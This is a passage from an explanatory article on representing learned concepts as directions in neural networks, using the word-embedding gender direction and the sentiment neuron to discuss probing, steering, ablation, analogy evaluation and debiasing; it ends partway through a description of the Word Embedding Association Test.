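# The gender direction and the sentiment neuron: describing learned concepts as single directions, and where that fails

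## What does it mean to say that a concept is a direction?

A neural network turns its input, such as a word, a product review or a photograph, into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Each list can be treated as a point in space. Researchers often describe a concept as a direction in that space, meaning that the concept gets stronger as the point moves that way. The general claim that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

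Most discussions of the subject use two examples. The gender direction, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2016, runs roughly from "he" to "she" in a space where each word is a point. The sentiment neuron, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2017, is a unit in a text-predicting network, and its value tracks whether a review is positive or negative.

Both examples became standard partly because they are easy to explain. The gender example requires only subtraction, and it connected geometry to a public concern that software picks up stereotypes from text. The sentiment example was striking because the network had learned to predict text without any sentiment labels. Gender is still the usual first example. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses it to define a concept direction, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues,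 2026) opens with the arithmetic of "king" and "queen".

### Points, directions and projections

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one point in its computation. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Language models use hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but lengths and right angles follow the same rules there as on paper.

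The simplest case is a word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector. A program learns these vectors from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. "Bank" therefore has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a place to keep money. Inside a running language model, the vector for a word also depends on the text before it. Most such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the name "residual stream" to the activation vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

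A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of an activation vector. A direction is a vector of length 1, and it can point anywhere. In a space of two neurons, (0, 1) is the direction of the second neuron, while (0.6, 0.8) mixes the two. A sentiment neuron is therefore a concept direction that lies along an axis. Whether the axes are special depends on the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that they are special in layers that apply a separate non-linear function to each coordinate. Nothing makes them special in a word embedding, because an engineer could rotate every word vector and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, changing all the coordinates without changing the model's outputs.

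To measure how strongly a concept is present in an activation vector, we take the dot product of the vector and the concept's direction, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is the projection of the vector onto the direction. If the concept is this direction, 2.6 is how much of the concept is present, and a negative number would mean its opposite.

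To remove the concept's direction from the vector (3, 1), we subtract the part that lies along it, 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). The projection of this remainder onto the direction is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so a test that uses only this projection would find no trace of the concept. But the remainder has length 1.8, compared with about 3.16 for the original vector, and it keeps whatever the network stored at right angles to the direction.

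In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda gives the usual reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. Networks mostly add numbers and multiply them by fixed weights, so a later layer can pick up a concept with a single projection if the concept has its own direction.

Some concepts may need more than one direction. A subspace is the set of all points you can reach by scaling and adding some chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two non-parallel directions give a plane. To remove a plane from a vector, you subtract the vector's components along two perpendicular directions in the plane, just as you subtract one component to remove a line.

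### Where a direction comes from

Researchers have to estimate a direction such as (0.6, 0.8) from data. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) describes several methods. The simplest is the mean difference: average the vectors of some positive words, subtract the average of some negative words, and scale the result to length 1. Another method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each coordinate and a threshold from labelled examples. The probe classifies an input as positive when the weighted sum of its coordinates exceeds the threshold. The weights, also scaled to length 1, are a direction.

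Principal component analysis ignores the labels. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and the next is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it. The first component may not match the concept of interest. Suppose two positive words are at (1, 5) and (1, −5), and two negative words are at (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). The mean difference is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate, the one that encodes sentiment. The first principal component points along the second coordinate, because the words spread out five times as far there. If every first coordinate is multiplied by ten, the first principal component points along the sentiment coordinate instead, although the vectors carry the same information as before. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the general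 point that principal components, unlike mean differences, presuppose a way of measuring length.

The best vector for reading a concept with a probe need not be the one along which the network stores it, though researchers commonly use one vector both to measure a concept and to change it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), for example, describes both operations along the same direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate the difference between reading and storage vectors with two features, "cat" and "happy", in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*

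Suppose a network adds (1, 0) for each unit of cat and (0.6, 0.8) for each unit of happy. A text with two units of cat and one of happy then has the vector (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the cat vector gives 2.6, which is too high because the unit of happy adds 0.6 in that direction. The weights (1, −0.75) give the correct amount of cat, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, because they are perpendicular to the happy vector. If the cat and happy vectors were perpendicular, these weights would be the same as the cat vector. But a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition, cannot keep all their vectors perpendicular.

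### Changing the vector

Reading a vector shows what information someone could extract from it, but a researcher has to change the vector and observe the effect to learn whether the network uses that information.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the vector (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection onto the direction from 2.6 to 4.6. If the output then shifts towards the concept, adding the direction is enough to cause that shift.

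Directional ablation performs the subtraction from the worked example while the model is running. It replaces the vector h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the direction, and the model continues from the result. If the behaviour disappears, the model needed that component. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) subtracts the component at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise add it back. A second run removes a random direction to check that removing any direction would not do the same damage.

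Patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) save an activation while the model processes "The Louvre is in" and paste it into the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the identity of the landmark. Directional patching, which Tigges and colleagues use, replaces only the activation's component along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

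What a patch can show depends on the second input. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence replaced the Louvre one, patching would find where the model stores the language of the prompt. Patching also has an advantage over steering, because the pasted value is one the model produced on some input, whereas a steering vector can push the activations to values they never take in normal use.

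### Four different claims

Someone who says that gender is a direction may mean any of four things. The concept may be *readable*, meaning you can decode it from the projection onto that direction. The direction may be *exhaustive*, meaning no information about the concept lies anywhere else. It may be *causal*, meaning that changing the projection changes what the network does. And the concept may be *one-dimensional*, with its values arranged along a line. People often confuse these claims. Lee and colleagues complain in particular that the literature confuses whether a concept is decodable with whether the network uses it, when a probe can only test the first.

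Readability is the easiest to establish, but even that depends on exactly which property you try to read. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on game records from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify pieces as black or white were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes trained to classify them as "mine" or "yours" were right 99 percent of the time. You can work out colour from ownership, or ownership from colour, if you know whose turn it is. But the relation between them reverses every time the turn changes, and a linear probe can't account for that because its weights are fixed.

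A perfect probe also doesn't guarantee that the concept shifts the vector in a consistent direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) draws this distinction. Suppose that changing one word from masculine to feminine moves its vector from (−1, 0) to (1, 3), and changing another moves it from (−1, 1) to (1, −4). The sign of the first coordinate always gives the gender, but the two shifts, (2, 3) and (2, −5), point in quite different directions.

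A direction can be readable without being exhaustive. Suppose a network stores the sentiment of a review twice, writing (1, 1) for a good review and (−1, −1) for a bad one. A probe on the first coordinate is right every time. If we set that coordinate to zero, the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a probe on the second coordinate is also right every time. Each coordinate is therefore readable, but neither is exhaustive. A researcher who found only the first coordinate would have no hint of the second copy, because the first probe already scores 100 percent. Only the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), is exhaustive, since removing it sends both vectors to (0, 0).

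Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, trace a version of the exhaustive claim back to Bolukbasi and colleagues: all the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace, which may span several directions. They also show how the claim can fail even when the concept isn't stored a second time elsewhere. In their toy language, the vertical axis holds whether a verb is singular or plural, and the horizontal axis holds which verb it is. "Walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. After the vertical axis is erased, the horizontal axis still carries all 0.88 bits of information about grammatical number, because knowing the verb is enough to determine it.

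Guerner and colleagues don't think the vertical axis is at fault there. They propose measuring the information as if the two axes varied independently, though they concede that this probably never holds in practice. Their method is a reasonable way to find where a network represents a concept. It is less useful for stopping a classifier from picking up on gender, because the real correlations will be present in the classifier's data and it can exploit them.

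The toy example with two copies also shows that a direction can be readable without being causal. If the rest of the network takes its input from the first coordinate alone, the second is still perfectly readable but has no effect on the output. A direction can also have a causal role that ablation misses. If the network prints "good" whenever *either* coordinate is positive, ablating the first coordinate of (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the network still prints "good", so the coordinate looks irrelevant. Yet adding 2 to the first coordinate of (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), which changes the output to "good". Heimersheim and Nanda work through this case as an OR gate. Researchers have found similar behavior in real transformers, where some components take over a function when the component that normally performs it is disabled. An ablation that doesn't change the output is therefore weak evidence that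 a direction has no causal role.

Calling a concept a direction implies that it is one-dimensional, which is the claim people most often leave unstated. Suppose a network stores the points of the compass as north (0, 1), east (1, 0), south (0, −1) and west (−1, 0). Projected onto (0.6, 0.8), they give 0.8 for north, 0.6 for east, −0.8 for south and −0.6 for west. These numbers all differ, so you can read the compass point off a single direction. But north and east are now 0.2 apart while north and west are 1.4 apart, although in the plane east and west are equally close to north. Steering along the direction also wouldn't turn the heading round the compass. It would move the point for south in a straight line through the space between the four points, which doesn't represent any heading. The concept needs the whole plane, and its representation can still be called linear because, as Yao and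 colleagues note, a plane through the origin is as much a linear subspace as a line is.

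## How was the gender direction found?

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described word2vec, a method for learning word embeddings quickly from very large amounts of text. The researchers, who worked at Google, removed the non-linear hidden layer from the neural language models of the time. This made the model cruder, but they could train it on billions of words. One version, skip-gram, goes through a text word by word and learns to predict the words up to ten places before and after each one.

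The resulting vectors supported a kind of arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose closest word is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 such questions in fourteen categories, including capital cities, plurals and a man–woman category with pairs such as "brother" and "sister". The search for the closest word skipped the three words in the question, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched the expected word. In one comparison, skip-gram vectors got 55 percent of the questions about meaning and 59 percent of the questions about grammar right. Random guesses from the vocabulary would almost never be right.

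If the king and queen analogy held perfectly, queen − king would be the same vector as woman − man. The four word vectors would form a parallelogram, and any pair of words that differ only in gender would give the same gender direction.

### Why the differences can be parallel

Nothing in word2vec's training mentions analogies, so the parallelograms need an explanation. It starts from what a dot product means in these models. Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, one for its role as the current word and one for its role as context. In the most common variant, training raises the dot product for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random, with k random pairs for each real one. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that, if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit the statistics exactly, the dot product settles at

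word · context = log p(context | word) − log p(context) − log k

where p(context | word) is the probability of finding the context word near the current word. Now compute this for "woman" and for "man" with the same context word, and subtract. The last two terms don't depend on the current word, so they cancel:

(woman − man) · context = log [ p(context | woman) / p(context | man) ]

The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" encodes how many times more likely each context word is to appear near "woman" than near "man". If the ratio for "queen" and "king" is the same for every context word, then queen − king and woman − man have the same dot product with every context vector. As long as the context vectors point in enough directions to span the space, this means the two differences are equal.

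Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, logarithms are to base 2, and the context vectors of "she" and "throne" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If "she" is eight times as likely near "woman" as near "man", and "throne" is equally likely near both, then woman − man is (3, 0). If the same ratios hold for "queen" and "king", queen − king is also (3, 0). But if "throne" is twice as likely near "king" as near "queen", queen − king becomes (3, −1), which is not parallel to woman − man.

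*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) gives the proof for vectors that fit the statistics exactly. The developers of GloVe, another embedding method, had conjectured the ratio condition four years earlier. Real vectors fit only approximately, and the errors are larger for word pairs that seldom occur together. On Wikipedia text, arithmetic solved 95.4 percent of the questions about well-known capitals, where a country and its capital typically occur together thousands of times. It solved only 9.2 percent of the questions about currencies, where the typical pair occurs together 19 times. It solved 83.6 percent of the questions about family words, the category that tests gender. Ambiguity also causes failures. "Open is to closed as high is to low" makes sense to a person, but each of those words has several meanings and only one vector.

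The exact proof doesn't fully cover a 300-dimensional embedding, which has far too few dimensions to fit the statistics of a whole vocabulary. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, had noticed that the resulting error seems to be larger than the margin between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up, so it could ruin the arithmetic. They modelled text as the output of a topic vector that drifts slowly through the space, with each word more likely to appear when its own vector points the same way as the topic. In this model the dot products approximate the right statistics even in few dimensions, and the errors largely cancel out if the word vectors spread evenly in all directions. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues cite measurements showing that skip-gram vectors generally don't spread evenly.

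Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, drop the assumption. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is feminine or masculine and whether it is royal. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute, so switching a word from masculine to feminine changes the same term in the same way whatever its other attributes are. Embeddings built from these logarithms satisfy every analogy exactly and need only about as many dimensions as there are attributes.

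The model also explains a surprising experimental result. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between the two members of every pair in a category from their Wikipedia statistics, and analogy accuracy hardly fell. Differences such as woman − man and queen − king depend little on sentences that mention both words in a pair, because each word occurs with thousands of others and the gender difference is spread across all of them.

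Real words are messier than lists of independent attributes, as the authors admit, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a 2025 result that gives a closed-form formula for the learned vectors. The vectors are the strongest patterns in a table of how often words occur together, relative to chance, and parallelograms follow when a few weakly correlated, discrete attributes generate that table. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) tested the role of the dot product by replacing it with a set of non-linear functions. Accuracy on the analogy test dropped substantially at every vector size tried, although the modified model had twice as many parameters per word.

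Additive analogies also appear outside word embeddings. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) looked for them in networks trained on short sequences of digits. There, the vector for 2 1 7, minus the one for 3 1 0, plus the one for 3 5 0, should give the vector for 2 5 7. The correct sequence ranked first 99.2 percent of the time. Digits in fixed positions are about as independent as attributes in data can be, so this is the best case for the theory.

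### From ten word pairs to one direction

By 2016 many programs used ready-made word2vec vectors to represent word meanings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) asked which stereotypes these vectors contained. They used Google's published 300-dimensional vectors, which were trained on a large collection of news articles. From the 50,000 most frequent entries they kept the 26,377 that were lower-case words or short phrases, and scaled every vector to length 1.

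"Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse" because writers mention what they find surprising, so a simple word count would wrongly make nursing a male occupation. In the embedding, "nurse" lies closer to the female words because its vector depends on all the contexts in which it appears.

A single pair of words is an unreliable source for the direction because words can have other uses. "Man", for example, can also mean a person of either sex, or be an exclamation or a verb. The group therefore chose ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

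To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers in the United States for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are male or female by stereotype, such as "sewing". They kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender on each list. They then used each pair to classify the words, labeling a word female if its vector was closer to that of the pair's female member. For vectors of length 1, this happens exactly when the word's projection onto the pair's difference (female minus male) is positive, so the check tests whether gender can be read from each difference.

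The pairs classified the words on the definitional list with accuracy ranging from 75 percent for Mary–John to 93 percent for daughter–son and herself–himself. On the stereotypical list, accuracy ranged from 75 to 91 percent. Female–male was the least accurate pair on that list, perhaps surprisingly, since its words name gender directly.

The next step combines the ten pairs. For each pair, the method subtracts the mean of the two vectors from each. If d is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he", this leaves +d/2 for "she" and −d/2 for "he", and removes whatever the two words have in common, such as being pronouns. The gender direction, g, is the first principal component of all twenty centred vectors.

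Centring within each pair matters because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of all the vectors you give it. If you gave it the ten differences, female minus male, their average would be the shared gender difference, and subtracting it would remove the difference you were trying to find.

Suppose she − he is (2, 0.5) and daughter − son is (2, −0.5). Their average is (2, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so the first principal component is (0, 1), the direction in which the pairs differ. If we instead subtract each pair's mean from its two words, we get ±(1, 0.25) for she and he and ±(1, −0.25) for daughter and son. These four vectors average to zero, so subtracting their average changes nothing. Their squares sum to 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second, so the first principal component is (1, 0), the direction the pairs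 share.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one component explained most of the variance in the ten differences. For comparison, they ran the same analysis a thousand times on sets of ten random vectors. Random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each of the ten components explains about a tenth of the variance, with the shares declining gradually. The steep drop after the first component in the gender data is good evidence that the ten differences point in roughly the same direction. It doesn't show whether the smaller components are noise or further aspects of gender.

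The paper acknowledges, more than its later reputation suggests, that the differences between gendered word pairs are not parallel. It describes the simple picture, in which "grandmother" is "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" is "wise" plus "guy", as a caricature. Different pairs carry different stereotypes, some words have extra meanings (you can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother one), and any finite text adds random variation. The paper also allows that the gender subspace could have more than one dimension, and it defines its methods for any number of them. Ben Schmidt, who had independently found gender bias in word embeddings in 2015, had proposed removing several dimensions, one for each pair.

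The word "male" has a positive projection onto g, which wrongly puts it on the female side of zero. "Female" has a larger projection, so comparing the two words still gives the right order. The authors guess that phrases like "male nurse" are responsible, since writers tend to specify "male" where readers would assume a woman.

### Measuring bias along the direction

A gender direction gives every word a score, including words whose definitions don't specify a gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues first scored occupations, using the she–he difference rather than g. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian. Those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protégé and philosopher.

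Ten crowd workers rated each occupation for stereotype, and the projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with their ratings, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The authors call this strong. It is clear evidence of a relationship, but many occupations rank differently in the embedding than in the crowd's ratings. Projections from a second embedding, trained with GloVe on web pages, correlated with the first set at 0.81, so the ordering of occupations isn't specific to news writing or to word2vec.

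The group also generated analogies automatically. An ordinary analogy question supplies three words, and the choice of the third can steer the answer. Here the program received only "she" and "he" and looked for pairs of words x and y for which x − y pointed most nearly in the same direction as she − he. The words in each pair also had to lie within a distance of 1 of each other, which for vectors of length 1 means an angle of at most 60 degrees. Without that limit, the best partner for almost any word was "her", because "her" is so feminine.

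Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of them accepted 72 pairs as appropriate analogies, such as queen–king and sister–brother. At least half saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. The workers answered the two questions separately, so a pair could pass both, as hairdresser–barber did. At least 49 of the 150 pairs therefore met neither threshold. These included pink–red, practicality–durability and "kinda"–guy, so a difference that points close to she − he doesn't always have much to do with gender.

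The paper then defines a single number for the whole embedding. For a set N of words that ought to be neutral,

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Each term is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between a word's vector and the gender direction g, raised to the power c. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the projection onto g. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 0, any overlap with g counts fully, however slight. With c = 1, the measure is the average size of the projection, which came to 0.08 for 327 occupations.

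Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial component along g. The figure is less impressive beside the average for random directions in 300 dimensions, which is about 0.046. A word with a cosine of 0.08 has less than 1 percent of its squared length along g, but a small component can still matter when nothing else separates two options. They imagine a search for a computer science student that returns two web pages identical except for the names John and Mary. If "computer programmer" lies slightly closer to "John", John's page comes first every time.

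DirectBias measures only how strongly each word, taken on its own, lies along g. Gender could also affect how neutral words relate to each other. For example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. To measure this effect, the paper removes the g component from both words, rescales the remainders to length 1 and calculates how much of the similarity is lost. If g = (1, 0, 0) and the words are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), their dot product is 0.36. Without the first coordinate they are perpendicular, so gender accounts for 100 percent of their similarity. The figure was 67 percent for "receptionist" and "softball". It was −1 percent for "pitcher" and "softball", as expected for two words related through the game. This measure also counts only what lies along g, so it cannot detect gender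 associations stored in other directions.

### The trouble with analogies

The paper's best-known result, which gives it its title, is that the embedding completes the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". That answer depends heavily on a rule that the search skips the words in the question.

For example, suppose "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 0), "king" at (0, 4) and "queen" at (2, 4.5). Then king − man + woman is (1, 4), which is 1 away from "king" and about 1.12 away from "queen", so the nearest word is "king". If we exclude "king" from the candidates, the answer becomes "queen", even though queen − king, which is (2, 0.5), is neither parallel to woman − man nor the same length. Still excluding "king", we could even subtract "woman" and add "man" instead, which gives king + man − woman = (−1, 4), and the answer would still be "queen" if no other word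 were nearer.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this happens. When he allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word was the third word in the question, in the position of "king", 93 percent of the time. In another 5 percent of cases it was the second word. He then excluded the question's words again and tried methods that should fail if the answers depended on the differences between word vectors. Returning the nearest neighbour of the third word, with no arithmetic, solved 70 percent of the plural questions. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it solved 45 percent. A plural evidently lies so close to its singular that almost any method will find it.

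Linzen also reversed the questions. If the difference between a city's vector and its state's were constant, going from state to city should be as easy as the reverse. For American cities, accuracy fell from 69 to 17 percent. A state has many cities, and their vectors can't all be the same distance and direction from the state's. For well-known capitals, where each country has just one, accuracy still fell from 90 to 53 percent.

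Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, examined how the usual rule against returning a word from the question affects evidence of bias. Without the rule, accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 74 to 21 percent. The answers to gender questions also changed. "He is to doctor as she is to what?" gives "nurse" with the rule and "doctor" without it. "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" gives "homemaker" with the rule and "computer programmer" without it. In both cases, the rule excluded the program's first choice, which was the unbiased answer. The rule is harmless for a question about kings and queens, where a repeated word would be wrong, but a repeated word is arguably the right answer to a question about doctors.

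Bolukbasi and colleagues discuss the exclusion in an appendix, and it is one reason they designed their own method for generating pairs. But the analogy in their title came from the ordinary method, as Nissim and colleagues point out. "Computer programmer" ranks 57,255th by frequency, so it wasn't in the 50,000-word vocabulary that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for their own analysis.

The newer method's answers also depend on its settings. With the 50,000-word vocabulary, the partner for "doctor" in the man–woman question is "doctors" if the distance limit is 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9, "midwife" at 1.0 and "woman" at 1.2. With 100,000 words, it is "gynecologist" at all four limits. "Gynecologist" may not reflect a stereotype about doctors, since a gynecologist is a doctor whose patients are women. Nobody can say which setting is correct, because the question has no agreed answer.

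Researchers can also choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias whose authors accidentally entered their query backwards, so they computed the reverse of the analogy they published. They still found an answer in the list that seemed to confirm the bias they expected. Because the method can seem to support a hypothesis even when run backwards, its results are poor evidence for that hypothesis.

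Linzen's tests still support some of the original finding, since adding the difference always beat the methods that ignored it. In one embedding, it was right on 60 percent of all the questions, against about 24 percent for taking the nearest neighbour. The differences do carry information about relations, though the amount varies greatly from one relation to another. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found the same unevenness when they compared parallelograms with people's judgments of how similar two relations are.

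Several researchers have since adopted a weaker claim. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, 2023) treats the differences as parallel without requiring them to have equal length. In the example above, where woman − man is (1, 0), queen − king could then be (2, 0), whereas a parallelogram would require it to be (1, 0) as well. The weaker condition is enough for finding a gender direction, because a direction doesn't depend on length.

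The exclusion rule also doesn't affect most of the evidence for g. Classifying the crowd's words, projecting occupations, correlating them with stereotype ratings and computing DirectBias don't involve a search for a nearest word. Nissim and colleagues themselves insist that embeddings contain human biases, and they object only to using analogies to show this. In the Google News vectors, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", regardless of which word the analogy program returns for "doctor".

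## What remains after the gender direction is removed?

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove stereotypes from the embedding but keep the meanings of words like "mother" and "king". Their method, hard debiasing, therefore removes the gender component from every word except those that specify a gender by definition. They picked 218 of these gender-specific words using dictionary definitions and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the Google News embedding, and the method treats the rest as neutral.

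### Neutralising and equalising

For each neutral word, the method subtracts the component along the gender direction g and rescales the remainder to length 1. This step is called neutralising:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "babysit" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Subtracting the component along g leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has length 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 to restore unit length gives the neutralised vector, (0, 0.8, 0.6).

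That doesn't yet make "babysit" equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words can also differ in other directions. If "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" is (−0.8, 0, 0.6), their dot products with the neutralised "babysit" are 0.64 and 0.36. A further step, equalising, changes the pair itself. It takes the mean μ of the two vectors and removes the mean's component along g, which leaves ν = μ − (μ·g)g. Both words receive ν as their shared part, and they then differ only along g:

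e′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The square root gives each new vector a length of 1. The word on the female side of the pair's mean gets the plus sign. In the example, μ is (−0.1, 0.4, 0.3) and ν is (0, 0.4, 0.3), so "grandmother" becomes (0.87, 0.4, 0.3) and "grandfather" becomes (−0.87, 0.4, 0.3). Both now have a dot product of 0.5 with "babysit". Measuring from the mean matters for "male" and "female", which both project onto the female side of zero. If the method measured from zero, both would get the plus sign and end up with the same vector.

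The two steps guarantee that every neutral word is exactly as similar to one member of an equalised pair as to the other, because the two members differ only along g and the neutral word has no component along g. The guarantee doesn't cover the similarity between two neutral words. Equalising also removes the extra meaning that "grandfather" has in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer version that preserves more of the original distances, but it removed less bias in their tests.

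Hard debiasing did well on the measures its developers chose. Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes before debiasing and 6 percent afterwards. The word completing "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points. However, the analogy test compares word pairs with the she − he direction, which is very close to the direction the method removes.

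There was less evidence about relations between gender-neutral words. Before debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations closest to "softball" on a line from "football" to "softball". Afterwards both ranked lower, but "bookkeeper" was still in the top five. According to the paper, there was no ground truth for this kind of bias, so the evidence was limited to examples.

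### Words that stay together

Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) systematically tested the relations between neutral words. They used the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe (Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, 2018), whose training pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector so that users can drop it. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, scored the rest by their projection onto he − she in the ordinary embedding, and tested whether those scores could be recovered after debiasing.

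In the hard-debiased embedding, a clustering program divided the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups, using only the distances between words. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words.

They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. It was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

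After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For their third test, Gonen and Goldberg therefore counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original bias.

| Test | Google News, ordinary | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe, ordinary | GN-GloVe |
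|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with male neighbours, general vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with male neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Removing the gender direction g hardly changes which words are neighbours, because g contributes little to their similarity. The dot product of two word vectors is the product of their projections onto g plus the dot product of their remaining components. Occupation words have an average projection of about 0.08, so g contributes about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to the similarity of two typical occupations.

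The remaining vectors can also encode the stereotype. Suppose the first coordinate is g and the second records whether a word appears in texts about caring for people or about physical work. Let "nurse" be (1, 2, 1), "receptionist" (1, 2, −1), "carpenter" (−1, −2, 1) and "captain" (−1, −2, −1). Setting the first coordinate to zero makes all four words neutral by the original definition, but the second still separates the two stereotypically female jobs from the two stereotypically male ones. The method for finding g would miss the second coordinate if defining pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son" didn't differ along it. These pairs show how words differ when only gender changes, but stereotypes also link gender to subject matter.

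The clustering method, k-means, assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between its groups is flat. A linear rule can therefore recover the original bias of at least 92.5 percent of the 1,000 clustered words. Gender can be read from the gender direction, but removing that direction leaves gender information that a linear classifier can still use.

It's debatable whether everything left over should be called gender. The most male-biased words included "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery", and the most female-biased included "bra", "breastfeeding", "diets" and "sew". A program that separated sport from clothing and family would classify many of these words correctly without representing gender, and an embedding that didn't distinguish sport from clothing would be useless. The experiments also concentrate on the most strongly biased words, which are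 the easiest to classify.

Gonen and Goldberg reply, in effect, that this distinction doesn't protect anyone. A program that screens job applications could learn from past decisions to favour words that men tend to use, even if it was given no names or pronouns. They think this is more likely to lead to discrimination than a sexist analogy is. They still consider g a good indicator of bias, but they object to treating it as the whole of the bias.

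### The association test

Gonen and Goldberg also used the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017. It takes two sets of target words, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female names. Each target word w gets a score, which is its average cosine with the attribute words in set A minus its average cosine with those in set B:

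s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test adds up the scores of one target set and subtracts the total for the other. It then shuffles the target words between the sets many times to measure how often chance gives a difference at least as large.

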